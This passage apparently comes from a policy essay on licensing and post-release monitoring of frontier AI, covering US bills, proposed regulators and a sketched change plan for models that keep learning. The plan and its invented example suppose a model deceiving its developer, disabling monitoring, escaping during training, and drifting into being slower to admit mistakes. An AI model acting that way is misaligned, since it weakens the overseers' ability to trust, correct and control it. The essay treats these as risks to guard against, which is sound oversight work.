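Advocates of monitoring reply that many effects of a general model appear only in use. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote *Safe before sale*, later joined Jamie Bernardi in arguing that governments should connect data on how people use models with reports of incidents and their wider effects. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also want more monitoring after release, in addition to testing before it. They would extend oversight to the systems that other companies build on a model and to the cloud services that run them.

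Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that expensive approval could protect large companies from smaller competitors. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would rather apply existing laws to the uses of AI in each industry. He also asks who would set the criteria for judging a developer's internal models and who would decide whether one was safe enough. These questions are hard to answer without an accepted measure of a model's values, and a licensing body might simply adopt the developers' own tests.

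*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, supports licensing, arguing that no company could pay for a catastrophe afterwards. That is a strong reason for a check before release, but it does not make the available checks more reliable.

Licensing also faces legal objections, though *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a general approval system would be constitutional in the United States. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would come close to creating one. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would review powerful models before release and again after "substantial modifications". It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead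 if the agency missed its deadline. A developer could not wait a month for each change to a model that learned every day, so the rules would need something like a change plan specifying which changes could proceed without review.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June takes a voluntary approach and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The FRONTIER Act, another bill, would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body might revise its tests faster than a government agency, but it could be too close to the companies it oversees.

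Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that sets a much higher bar for intervention. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the government could block a model only if it had a judge's order and the model posed an imminent danger of harm on the scale set in California's SB 53. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but the danger from a gradual drift in a model's values would seldom look imminent until late.

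Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many voters said AI had influenced their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any new AI policy is still unclear.

### A sketch of a change plan

The table below sketches what a change plan for a frontier model that keeps learning could contain. No regulator has adopted it. It is meant for a developer that runs the model on its own computers and has not published the parameters.

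| Part of the plan | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | The parts of the system that may learn, the data they may learn from, and the tools the model may use |
| Capability limits | Margins for useful abilities and ceilings for dangerous ones, compared with both the approved version and the latest |
| Conduct limits | Maximum rates for a few specific acts, such as deceiving the developer or disabling monitoring, using some tests that the regulator keeps private |
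| Side effects | A comparison of the old and new versions on real requests outside the purpose of the update |
| Human judgement | Testers who may hold back an update that passes every test, with a written reason |
| Staged release | A small first group of users, and conditions for expanding it |
| Reversal | Saved copies of parameters and memories, a deadline for restoring them, and regular practice |
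| Work before release | Limits on what the model can reach during training and testing, and a duty to report escapes |
| Expiry | A full review every six months, without which the permission to make changes lapses |

Suppose an office agent learns from its work only by adding to a store of notes. (The figures here are invented.) Each week the developer compares the updated agent with the current one on past requests. It compares only simple decisions, such as whether to send a message, ask for permission or refuse, because Usama and Qadir's method does not yet work for open-ended text. The two versions differ on 3% of the requests that the update should not have affected, which is within the 5% limit. The updated agent also passes its conduct tests.

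The developer gives the update to 1% of customers, and one of its testers notices that the agent has become slower to admit mistakes, which no test in the plan measures. Under the plan, the tester can stop the release while the developer investigates and writes a new test. In OpenAI's case, the testers had doubts, but the company could overrule them.

*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on a small scale, in which a security program automatically develops and tests its own improvements, but a human must approve any new model before it reaches users. The program first tries the changes that take the fewest resources and are easiest to reverse, such as new instructions, and retrains the model only if those aren't enough. A regulator could ask frontier developers to follow the same order.

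These controls would turn continual learning into a series of weekly releases, which would reduce its benefit. If separate copies of an agent learned from millions of users, the regulator would have to approve the learning method instead of each copy, as the FDA does for devices that vary between sites. The regulator could also limit how much each copy may learn and require the developer to test a random sample of copies.

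The conduct limits would be the weakest part of the plan, because they cover only the few acts that somebody has thought to test. Until there are better measures of a model's values, the regulator could also restrict what the model can do. For example, an agent that can prepare a payment but needs a person to send it will do less damage if its values change.
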